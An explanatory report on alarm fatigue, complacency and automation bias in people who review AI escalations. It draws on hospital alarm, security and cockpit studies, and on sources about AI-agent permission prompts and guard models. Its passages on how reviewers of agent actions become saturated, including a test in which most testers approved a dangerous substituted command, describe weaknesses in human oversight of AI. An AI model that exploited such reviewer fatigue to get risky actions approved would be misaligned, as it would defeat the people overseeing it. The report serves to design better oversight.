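# Alarm fatigue and automation bias in human review of AI: designing uncertainty signals and escalation policies

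## How AI escalation works and how its human reviewers fail

Alarm fatigue and automation bias are two ways people fail when supervising automated systems. Someone with alarm fatigue has received so many warnings, most of them pointless, that they no longer respond properly to the ones that matter. Someone with automation bias gives a machine's recommendation more weight than the other available evidence justifies. Researchers studied both in hospitals, cockpits and control rooms long before the current wave of AI. Both matter again because a common way to keep AI systems safe is to have the system handle most cases alone and pass the doubtful ones to a person.

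That handover is an *escalation*. The *escalation policy* is the set of rules that determine which cases go to a person, to whom, and how urgently. Designing one takes more than software engineering because, although most of the policy is software, its last component is a person who gets tired and who learns from experience what usually happens after they click "approve".

### From case to decision

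Suppose a breast-screening clinic uses AI to read mammograms. For each image, the AI gives an answer, such as "no sign of cancer", and an *uncertainty signal*, which is any output that shows how likely the AI is to be wrong, such as a score, a flag, or a hedged sentence in a written report. Software compares the signal with a *threshold*, the value above which a case goes to a person. A radiologist reviews each escalated image and confirms or replaces the AI's answer. No radiologist sees the images below the threshold. The clinic then sends the patient an all-clear or calls her back for more tests.

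In a security team, the chain starts with software that monitors the company's network. If someone logs in at three in the morning from a country where the firm has no staff, the software gives the login a high score and puts an alert in an analyst's queue. The analyst either locks the account or closes the alert as harmless.

With AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer instead of just answering questions, the case to review is a proposed action. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) models the sorting step by giving each action *a* a risk score *s(a)* between 0 and 100. The action runs automatically if *s(a)* is below the threshold θ and otherwise waits for a human. Real products can be cruder. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, long asked its user by default before it ran a command or changed a file, so whether it asked depended on the kind of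 action. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In the newer "auto mode", a second AI model can block the agent's actions. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route, and the user gets involved only after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in one session.

An AI system may not escalate a doubtful case to a human. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a system can detect high uncertainty and still carry on because nobody built a way to hand over the case. In its example, a welfare system that finds a mismatch between income records and a claimant's declared income should alert a human operator and, if necessary, hand over the case. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes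 a harder problem, in which a usually reliable model is given an image unlike those it was trained on and wrongly predicts a low cancer risk with full confidence. No uncertainty threshold will catch such a case if the uncertainty signal is low.

### Ten thousand cases a day

In a hypothetical example, an AI handles 10,000 cases a day and gets 200 of them wrong. Its uncertainty signal flags 80% of the wrong cases and 10% of the right ones. Every flagged case goes to a human reviewer.

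| | AI was wrong | AI was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 160 (hits) | 980 (false alarms) | 1,140 |
| Not escalated | 40 (misses) | 8,820 (correct rejections) | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The labels come from signal detection theory, the standard framework for judging alarms. A *hit* is an escalated case in which something was wrong, and a *false alarm* is an escalated case in which nothing was. A *miss* is an error that never reached a reviewer. A *correct rejection* is a sound case that the system did not escalate.

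The figure that matters most to the reviewer is the *positive predictive value*, the share of escalated cases in which something really was wrong. Here it is 160 out of 1,140, or 14%. Six out of every seven cases in the queue are fine. That may look odd for a signal that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags only 10% of correct answers, but correct answers outnumber errors by 49 to 1, and a tenth of a very large pile is bigger than four fifths of a small one. In terms of rates:

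0.02 × 0.80 / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.016 / 0.114 ≈ 0.14

The 0.02 is the base rate, the share of all cases that the AI gets wrong. Lowering it can make the reviewer's job duller, because a smaller share of the flagged cases are real errors. Suppose the developers improve the AI until it makes only 50 errors a day, while the signal works as before. The queue now holds 40 hits and 995 false alarms. The reviewer's load has barely fallen, from 1,140 cases to 1,035, but the positive predictive value has dropped from 14% to just under 4%.

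The corresponding figure for unescalated cases is the *negative predictive value*, the share of them in which nothing was wrong. Here it is 8,820 out of 8,860, or 99.5%. Even at that rate, 40 errors a day take effect without any human seeing them.

### What the reviewer does

*Alarm fatigue* is a reduced response to alerts after exposure to many of them, especially false or irrelevant ones. *Alert fatigue*, a primer from the US government's health-quality agency, AHRQ, describes how busy workers become desensitised to safety alerts and then ignore them or respond badly. An intensive-care nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* described not checking when a patient had been on the ward for days and the same alarm kept sounding: "I would just press the button to silence it."

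Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found no agreed definition of alarm fatigue, though most described staff who respond late, grow sceptical of the alarm system, turn the volume down or switch alarms off. They also counted 27 methods of measuring it, mostly questionnaires, so two studies that report alarm fatigue may have measured different things. When the alerts are requests for permission, the problem is usually called approval fatigue, which Anthropic describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

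*Automation complacency* is checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants. A person who rarely checks a system that rarely fails may be using their time well. In the invented example, a supervisor who spot-checks the unescalated cases will find an error in about one of every 220. After a hundred clean cases, the supervisor could naturally conclude that the checks are a waste of time. Whether that is complacent depends on how much harm each of the 40 daily errors does.

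A reviewer with *automation bias* may well look at the case but gives the machine's advice too much weight. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians with this bias as accepting an automated system's guidance and stopping their search for confirming evidence.

Suppose an AI escalates a mammogram that it has wrongly labelled clear. A radiologist with alarm fatigue dismisses the flag without opening the image. A complacent radiologist opens it but skips the comparison with last year's scan, because the AI's readings are nearly always right. A radiologist with automation bias makes the comparison and notices a new shadow, but still signs off "no sign of cancer" because the AI found none. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concluded, however, that complacency and automation bias overlap, that attention plays the central part in both,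 and that both occur in experts as well as beginners.

Researchers sort the resulting mistakes by what the system did beforehand. An *omission error* is a failure to act because the system raised no alert. A *commission error* is following a wrong recommendation. Participants in the experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* made both kinds. They overlooked prescribing errors when the software gave no warning, and they acted on false warnings. In the 10,000-case example, the 40 misses can easily lead to omission errors. A reviewer makes a commission error by confirming one of the 160 wrong answers in the queue, or by overturning a correct answer merely because the system flagged it.

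A second pair of terms describes the reviewer's behaviour, whether or not it leads to a mistake. *Compliance* is acting when the system alerts, and *reliance* is taking no action when it does not. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) set out the distinction, which is useful because an observer can record both behaviours without guessing how much the reviewer trusts the system. In principle, compliance should depend on the system's positive predictive value and reliance on its negative predictive value. A reviewer who knows that most alerts are false has reason to respond less readily to them, but no reason to worry more when the system is silent.

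Compliance and reliance are not fully independent. In a laboratory task with 32 students, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that false alarms lowered both, whereas misses appeared to lower only reliance. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, found a similar asymmetry among 60 students who searched blurred images for a target digit. When a quarter of the alerts were false, the students gave no weight to the system's all-clears, even though 90% of those were correct. Both were short experiments in which half of all trials contained a real problem, compared with 2% in the invented example, so their numbers will not apply to an AI review queue. But false alarms in such a queue probably still make reviewers trust the system less when it raises no alert, in addition to taking time to dismiss.

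### Opposite failures, same click

Alarm fatigue and automation bias seem like opposites, because alarm fatigue leads reviewers to give the system too little weight and automation bias leads them to give it too much. They also seem to need opposite treatments, since fatigued reviewers need reasons to take alerts seriously and biased reviewers need reasons to doubt the AI's answers. Making the AI more reliable does not solve the problem by itself, because people can stop catching errors when a system has a reliable record.

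AI escalation links alarm fatigue to automation bias. A heart monitor's alarm indicates only that something may be wrong with the patient. An escalated AI case usually includes both the AI's answer and a flag that the answer may be wrong. A reviewer who ignores the flag still has to resolve the case, and the quickest way is to approve the AI's answer. As a result, a reviewer who distrusts the flags ends up deferring to the AI.

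According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, users of imperfect decision support are least likely to catch an error when the system has been generally reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. Trust in the system and tiredness are both common on an ordinary afternoon, so the same reviewer can read every case carefully at nine in the morning and approve cases with little scrutiny by four.

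Writers on AI agents have begun to treat alarm fatigue and automation bias as a single problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which agents produce work faster than people can review it, automation bias leads reviewers to over-trust the output, repeated approval requests wear down their scrutiny, and review becomes a reflex. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also list approval fatigue, automation bias and complacency together as pressures on people who oversee agents. The effect can be large. In a test described by Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command that had replaced one of their ordinary permission prompts. The refusal rate alone doesn't show how many of the others had stopped reading and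 how many read the command and trusted the agent.

### When an escalation adds safety

An escalation policy can only send cases to a person, so it improves safety only if that person can still tell a bad case from a good one. The 10,000-case example shows how much the outcome depends on that ability.

A perfect reviewer corrects all 160 errors in the queue, leaving 40 a day. A reviewer who approves everything corrects none, so all 200 remain, as they would without a queue, but the organisation has paid for 1,140 reviews and a person has signed off on the 160 errors in the queue. A reviewer who no longer reads the cases but rejects 7% of them at random, perhaps to look diligent, can make things worse. That reviewer stops about 11 of the 160 errors and overturns about 69 of the 980 correct answers. If every needless reversal counts as an error, the day ends with nearly 260 errors, against 200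 with no review.

To assess a reviewer, we need to know which cases they reject, because the approval rate alone would not show that this one rejects at random. Someone who judged every case correctly would approve 86% of the queue, because 86% of it is fine, and the random rejecter approves 93%. Claude Code's users also accepted 93% of its requests, which doesn't by itself prove they were careless. If nearly all of the requests were harmless, accepting nearly all of them was correct.

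The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems and expects overseers to stay alert to automation bias, but Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks barely address whether people can realistically do so at each decision. The EDPS concludes that if an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if a person is formally responsible for it.

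More escalation is therefore not always safer. Turan compares a guard (the software that decides which agent actions need approval) that escalates five actions a day with one that escalates five hundred. The reviewer who gets five requests reads each one, but the reviewer who gets five hundred is primed to keep approving by the three-hundredth harmless request, and a malicious action late in the stream goes through. Turan then simulated escalation policies on 125 agent actions, deliberately weighted towards hard cases. With a reviewer who stays reliable for 25 reviews and then declines, the best policy escalated 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when everything was escalated.

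Those percentages are weak evidence of how real reviewers perform. Turan assumed that reliability falls by two percentage points for every review beyond the 25th, and acknowledges that the result follows from that assumption. If reviewers never tired, escalating everything would be the safest choice. The case for escalating less therefore depends on how quickly real people stop responding as alerts accumulate.

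## Recognise when reviewers get too many alerts

Intensive-care wards show how many alerts a small group of people can face. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult units at the University of California, San Francisco. In 31 days, the monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, an average of 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes at each bed.

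Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms of six types. They could see all seven heart traces, while the bedside screen displays only two, and pairs who rated the same alarms agreed 95% of the time. They judged 88.8% of the alarms false. That rate covers only these six types, not all two and a half million alarms. One patient, whose heartbeat registered weakly in most of the traces, produced 45% of the alarms they judged. The rate also varied a lot by type. About 97% of the alarms for ventricular bradycardia, a slow rhythm, were false, compared with 32% for ventricular fibrillation, which kills within minutes. A nurse who learned to doubt all rhythm alarms equally would greatly underestimate how often the most urgent one is real.

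A correct alarm may still require no action. Drew and colleagues examined 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 were for episodes lasting at least 30 seconds, the point at which treatment guidelines apply, and all 12 were life-threatening.

Hospital researchers therefore often count *actionable* alarms instead of true ones. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, call an alarm actionable if staff intervene within a set time to stop the patient getting worse. Looking at the patient or changing the alarm's limits doesn't count as intervening. An alarm is therefore nonactionable if a nurse checks the patient, sees that all is well and leaves. By the same standard, an escalation is nonactionable if the reviewer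 reads the case carefully and finds the AI's answer correct.

Recent publications report as low a share of actionable alarms as older ones did, partly because they quote the same measurements. Klopfenstein and colleagues cite earlier studies in which fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms were actionable. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reports that 72% to 99% of alarms were nonactionable in early studies and up to 94% in newer reviews. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) adds new data from a Kenyan newborn unit, where 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. Most of these short alarms were probably unnecessary, but some may have stopped because a nurse stepped in.

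Of these settings, a British service for cancer patients is the most like an AI review queue. Software screens the symptoms that patients report and passes worrying ones to staff. *Implementing UK Oncology Nursing Society–Informed Digital Symptom Triage With Episode-Based Review* (2026) found that 24 of 62 alert episodes, or 39%, needed action. It found no sign of alert fatigue, but so few episodes would be unlikely to cause it.

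Much of the load comes from settings nobody has adjusted. One of the San Francisco patients had a persistent irregular rhythm and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute. The monitor's upper limit was 130. Nobody raised the limit or turned the repeated rhythm alarm into a silent message, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

### Do people slow down?

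Alarm counts don't measure how staff react to alarms. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) studied this in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* by filming 36 nurses for 210 hours at a children's hospital. They timed how long a nurse took to enter the room, or look in, when a potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was there. They compared that time with the number of nonactionable alarms the same child had set off in the previous two hours. All times in the table are in minutes.

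| Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: modelled response | Ward: modelled response | Ward: half of alarms answered within | Ward: three quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| 30–79 | 5.3 | 11.5 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 15.6 | 8.3 | 57.6 |

The modelled response times rise steadily in both places, but the raw ward figures that Bonafide and colleagues report are more uneven. After 80 or more nonactionable alarms, the nurses' median response time had barely changed, but the slowest quarter of responses took almost an hour or longer. A manager who tracked only the median on that ward would have missed these delays.

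The study can't establish that the earlier alarms caused the delay. The researchers sought out nurses whose patients had high alarm rates, and the sample was too small to adjust for workload or how ill each child was. A nurse who has answered several alarms for one child may also have learned why the monitor keeps sounding. Only 1% of the ward's alarms for clinical conditions needed action, so waiting was seldom a mistake.

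A larger video study at the same hospital suggests that nurses keep some ability to pick out urgent alarms. It covered 551 hours, 38 nurses and 100 children, and 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable, according to *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms* (Becker's Hospital Review). The median response time was 10.4 minutes, but *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (HealthDay, 2017) reports that nurses reached the critical cases in about a minute on average. *Alarm fatigue* (Fierce Healthcare) reports that nurses were also faster when they had only one patient, early in a shift, and after answering an alarm that needed intervention. The last finding fits the idea that people adjust to how often an alarm has recently been worth answering.

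### Overload or desensitisation

Researchers give two explanations for why people respond less to alerts. The *overload* explanation is that people receive more information than they have time or attention to sort, so they miss useful alerts among the useless ones. The *desensitisation* explanation is that people stop noticing an alert because they have seen it so often, even if they have plenty of time.

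In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both accounts on three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City. The clinicians' software reminded them about recommended care, such as a flu vaccine that was due, and warned them about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about a fifth of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

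Clinicians who got more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, as we would expect if overload is the cause. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. A reminder counted as a repeat if the same clinician had already seen it for the same patient that year. These are relative changes, so one more reminder per visit would take an acceptance rate of 20% to 14%, and two more would take it to about 10%.

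The number of patients and visits made no difference, so being busy did not by itself explain lower acceptance. Acceptance was lower when patients had more illnesses, but that link narrowly lost statistical significance after adjustment. The analysis compares clinicians with each other, so an unmeasured difference between them could explain part of the result.

To look for desensitisation, the researchers followed six newly introduced reminders for at least six months each. Only one showed an early peak and then a decline. It was a flu-vaccine reminder for patients over 65, which would decline anyway as the season went on and people got vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders are weak evidence against desensitisation. These clinicians were also seeing thousands of alerts a year in the same software, so they may already have been desensitised when the new reminders were introduced.

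Other evidence does point to desensitisation. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 junior doctors in Australia. Several said they read an alert properly the first time and clicked through it from then on. Some had broken the habit after making a mistake or changing jobs, but it tended to come back. One said that after a while "your brain kind of becomes complacent again".

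Both mechanisms probably operate, but it matters which one dominates because the remedies differ. Overloaded reviewers need fewer uninformative alerts, while for desensitised reviewers it would help more to retire old alerts or change how they look. Ancker's much larger dataset gives better support to overload. Repeated alerts are an obvious place to start cutting, since they made up about a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug warnings.

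But removing every repeat would also remove useful alerts. When clinicians had overridden the first reminder, they overrode 88% of later copies, or 99.9% for drug warnings. When they had accepted the first reminder, they overrode only 52% of later copies and acted on the rest. An escalation policy could likewise stop repeating a flag that the reviewer has already considered and dismissed for the same case, unless the case has changed.

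Some studies have found no link between the number of alerts and the share overridden. Ancker and colleagues cite two, including an influential systematic review. In some settings, a link may be hard to detect because clinicians already reject more than 99% of drug warnings, so extra warnings can't raise that rate much. The content of alerts may also matter more than their volume, since ten useful alerts might get a better response than three useless ones.

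Experiments that remove alerts are easy to misread. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues, 2018), 30 nurses and nursing assistants looked after mannequins in a simulated ward. Half faced 18 alarms under default settings, and the other half faced 11 under settings adapted to the patient. The first group dealt with 69% of their alarms and the second with 87%.

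The seven missing alarms were all nonactionable, and both groups faced the same eight alarms that needed action. If everyone dealt with all eight, the default group handled 44% of the remaining alarms and the other group 51%, so nearly all of the apparent improvement came from having fewer nonactionable alarms to skip. The fall in mishandled alarms, from 9.5% to 2.6% of those addressed, is better evidence of a real gain, although the removed alarms may also have been the confusing ones. Ancker and colleagues also cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. The same caution applies there, because removing alerts that people always override lowers the override rate even if nobody reads the rest more carefully.

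### Crying wolf

Laboratory psychologists have found that people learn from experience how much to trust an alarm. This is a simpler explanation than overload, and it can also explain why a reviewer with time to open every case would leave some unopened, which overload can't. In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz used the term "false alarm effect" for the loss of credibility after a threat fails to arrive.

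In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about 90% of participants answered alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were real, a habit known as *probability matching*. If 75% of alarms were real, for example, these participants would answer about 75% of them. The other 10% of participants answered either all of the alarms or none.

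A reviewer who matches would miss most of the errors in the invented queue of 1,140 escalated cases, of which 160, or 14%, contain an error. Suppose the cases look alike until someone opens them. The reviewer examines 14% of the queue, about 160 cases. Only 14% of those contain an error, so the reviewer finds about 22 errors and misses the other 138. When the developers improve the AI and the positive predictive value drops below 4%, the same reviewer examines 40 cases and finds one or two errors.

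A reviewer who matches the share of flags they open to the positive predictive value therefore catches that same share of the escalated errors. When cases look alike, one of two extremes, dismissing every flag or opening every flag, always does at least as well as matching. At a positive predictive value of 14%, a reviewer who dismisses every flag is right 86% of the time, while one who matches is right about 76% of the time (0.14² + 0.86²). If missing an error is much worse than making a needless check, the reviewer should open every flag.

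Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have a low predictive value. But reviewers can do better than the matching calculation because they don't choose cases at random. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) found that nurses used clinical and contextual details to decide how to respond, and that they judged intervention necessary in only 7% of the responses observed. Someone reviewing AI outputs can do the same only if the queue shows enough about each case to tell which ones look more worrying.

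False alarms and misses do different kinds of damage, as in the laboratory task by Dixon and colleagues. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked pilots' eyes to study where their attention goes in each case. The pilots flew simulated drones while an automatic monitor checked for system faults. Some pilots had a monitor that was 60% reliable and tended to give false alerts, while others had an equally reliable one that tended to miss faults.

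In related drone experiments, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the pilots' other tasks. An operator who expects misses has to keep checking the instruments, which takes attention from everything else. In an AI review team, too many false alarms would mostly harm the handling of escalated cases. Reviewers who know the system misses cases would instead spend their time checking the ones it had passed.

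### Security analysts and browser users

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 and interviewed 21 members of security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network for attacks. The 99% is a perception rather than a count, but the practitioners agreed that false alarms took up much of their day. In many of these cases, the software had correctly detected the behaviour it was looking for, but the behaviour was legitimate, as when an administrator scans the company's own machines. The researchers call such alarms *benign triggers*.

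They resemble the true heart alarms that stop after ten seconds. A more accurate detector wouldn't remove them, because the detection is already right. Information about what is normal in that organisation would help, but it is often in the analysts' heads rather than in the software.

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports on more than 25 million security warnings shown in Chrome and Firefox. When the browser could not verify a website's encrypted connection, Chrome users clicked through 70% of the warnings and Firefox users 33%. The browsers' warnings differed in wording and in the number of clicks needed to get past them, and their users may have differed too. Firefox also remembered users' exceptions for sites by default, so its users saw fewer repeat warnings. Whatever the causes, such a wide gap is evidence that people don't inevitably ignore warnings.

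Brain scans provide some of the most direct evidence for desensitisation. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) repeatedly showed security warnings to 25 people in a scanner. Activity in areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw the same warning, but dropped less when the warning's appearance changed. Reduced visual processing doesn't necessarily lead to worse decisions, and the participants had nothing at stake. But the drop came far too soon for tiredness or workload to explain it.

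Security teams now use AI to cope with the load, and different uses affect fatigue differently. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly asked it to interpret technical data, such as an unfamiliar command, or to improve their writing, and made the final decisions themselves. This help may shorten the work on each alert, but it doesn't reduce the number of alerts they have to review.

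Suppose an AI closes some alerts by itself, removing 90% of the false alarms from the invented queue but also 5% of the real errors. The reviewer now gets 250 cases instead of 1,140, and 61% of them contain an error. A reviewer who acts on the same share of alerts as the share that are real would catch about 92 errors instead of 22. However, no person would see the eight errors the AI removed, so whether the change is worthwhile depends on how serious those eight are.

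### Signs of fatigue in the logs

A log of alerts and responses can reveal fatigue, but every pattern in it has an innocent explanation as well.

| Pattern in the log | Reason to suspect fatigue | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The slowest responses get slower after a run of false alarms | Reviewers expect the next alert to be false too | Reviewers are busy with a real problem |
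| Reviewers act on a smaller share of alerts when more arrive together | Reviewers can't sort the useful alerts from the rest | The extra alerts really are less useful |
| Decisions take less time than reading the case would | Reviewers click by habit | Reviewers recognise a familiar and harmless type of case |
| Reviewers silence or close alerts without opening them | Reviewers have stopped checking | Reviewers already know the answer from elsewhere |
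| Urgent alerts wait as long as routine ones | Reviewers no longer tell them apart | The urgency labels are unreliable |

The last pattern is the most concerning. The nurses who took ten minutes to respond to a typical alarm and one minute to respond to a critical one were still telling them apart, and their slowness with typical alarms may have been sensible. It would have been dangerous if they had also taken ten minutes to respond to critical alarms.

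Some of these patterns are common even in well-equipped hospitals. In *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, Ron, Barnett and colleagues (2025) stationed observers in two Israeli intensive-care units to record visible reactions to monitor alarms, counting even a raised head. In the adult unit, half of the alarms got no visible reaction, even though the researchers had excluded those they judged irrelevant. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, 61% of nurses' responses were ineffective before a training programme, and 53% were still ineffective afterwards. Ineffective responses were those in which nurses silenced the alarm, delayed, ignored it or switched it off without looking for the cause.

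These researchers learned more by watching people at work than they would have from a log alone. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* describes monitor records that distinguish silenced alarms from those that ended by themselves, but do not show whether a nurse had helped the baby in the meantime. Approval logs for AI agents have a similar gap. In the permission-prompt test mentioned earlier, an approval of a dangerous command would look like any other approval unless someone also checked the command.

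Asking the reviewers helps fill the gap. In a São Paulo survey, *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units* (2026), 28 of 33 nurses and 41 of 59 nursing technicians agreed that frequent false alarms reduced their attention or response. Newton and colleagues argue that researchers should collect such reports alongside override rates and response times, because fatigue is partly a state of mind. Their interviews also show that response speed can be misleading. Some doctors said that an alert they dismissed at once had still made them think, and many didn't feel fatigued by alerts they could recognise at a glance. Self-reports are limited, though, because people who have stopped noticing alerts may be unaware of it.

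A high override rate may mean that the reviewers are worn out, that the alerts are bad, or both. It is the measure most people use, because it is easy to calculate and often shocking. Ancker and colleagues cite rates of 49% to 96% across clinical alert systems, and Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, put the rate above 90% for drug-interaction alerts. But a doctor may override a warning because the patient has taken both drugs together for years without trouble, or for some other reason the software can't detect. Even the perfect reviewer of the invented queue dismisses 86% of the flags.

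To separate these possibilities, someone has to judge whether the overrides were right. Ancker and colleagues describe a study of drug-interaction alerts in which experts reviewed patients' charts to identify inappropriate overrides. The only factor associated with these overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time. A team that reviews AI output could likewise check a random sample of dismissed flags. If the share of wrong dismissals is much higher on days with many flags than on days with few, and the cases were about equally difficult, the reviewers are probably getting too many alerts.

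## Recognise when reviewers trust the AI too much

A reviewer with a short queue can still miss the AI's errors, because an AI that is usually right gives people little reason to look for them. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of this, from 40 people in a simulated cockpit. The participants steered with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks by hand while a computer monitored four gauges for faults. They also had to catch any fault the computer missed.

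*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the set-up for a group of 24 adults. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. When the computer detected a fault, a red light came on and the computer fixed it in four seconds. When the computer missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the only sign of the fault was a pointer that had drifted off centre. The fault then cleared itself after ten seconds.

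For half of the participants, the computer's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for some of these participants and 9 for the rest. For the other half, its reliability alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Participants caught 82% of the computer's failures when its reliability varied but only 33% when it was constant, and the difference appeared within about 20 minutes.

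The level of reliability made no significant difference. People whose computer missed seven faults in every block did no better than people whose computer missed two, so frequent failures alone didn't keep them alert. The researchers suggest that people form a fixed view of a machine that behaves consistently, and that varying its reliability prevents this. Most AI products probably resemble the constant-reliability condition, since their error rate seldom changes much from day to day.

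Taking the averages at face value, a computer that always caught 87.5% of faults, backed by a person who caught a third of the rest, would catch about 92%. The computer with varying reliability caught only 72% on average, but people caught enough of the faults it missed to bring the combined figure to about 95%. In the last 20 minutes, the computer stopped catching faults. People used to constant reliability improved, but they still did worse than people used to varying reliability.

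When participants had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly all of the failures, whether or not the computer's reliability varied. In Molloy and Parasuraman's follow-up, *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), the automation failed once in a half-hour session. About half of the participants who had other tasks noticed the failure, and they were less likely to notice it late in the session than early. A single failure is closer to what someone supervising a good AI would face.

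### Attention goes to other work

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* attributes these results to competition for attention. Complacency appears when people have manual tasks to do alongside an automated one. The manual tasks need constant input and the automated one seems not to, so people shift their attention to the manual tasks. On this account, a reviewer who is neither lazy nor mistaken about the AI may still stop checking it because they have a phone to answer and forty other cases to finish.

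The same review found that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Telling staff to stay vigilant is therefore unlikely to be enough as an organisation's main safeguard. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, so adding a second reviewer who sees the same AI answer may not help much.

The researchers in the cockpit experiment gave participants conflicting instructions, telling them to focus on steering and fuel but also to supervise the automation and catch its failures. This may have lowered everyone's detection rate, but it can't explain the gap between the groups because both got the same instructions.

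An earlier experiment looked for complacency and mostly failed to find it. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989), 40 students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Half of them had a computer aid that warned of conflicts, meaning aircraft at the same altitude on the same flight path. The aid missed two conflicts, one early and one late. Each group of 20 students had 40 chances to catch these two conflicts. The group with the aid caught 35, and the group without it caught 36.

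The aided students took longer to spot the early conflict, averaging 28 seconds compared with 14 for the unaided students. By the end of the session the difference was small (26 seconds compared with 24) and not statistically significant. Thackray and Touchstone had predicted that reliance on the aid would instead grow over the session.

With only forty chances per group, a true difference of ten percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. But the result also fits the attentional account fairly well. The students had no steering or fuel to manage, and the researchers had told them that backing up the aid was an important part of their job. Parasuraman's participants also did well when they had only one task. Thackray and Touchstone cautioned that two hours with motivated students couldn't show how controllers would perform with a system that hardly ever failed.

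### Is "complacency" only a label?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, use complacency as their main example of an everyday notion that passes for science. They make three objections. Researchers who attribute a missed signal to complacency have only relabelled it, not broken the behaviour into parts they can measure. The explanation can't be proved wrong, since any miss can count as evidence for it. And people readily apply it to situations it wasn't meant to cover. Dekker and Hollnagel would rather study what people do than infer their state of mind.

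Moray and Inagaki (2000), quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, also object that calling behaviour complacent unfairly blames the operator for failing to detect signals. An operator with three tasks can't look at everything at once, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some faults that last ten seconds. A miss therefore doesn't show that the operator checked too little. To show that, a researcher needs a standard for how often the operator should have looked.

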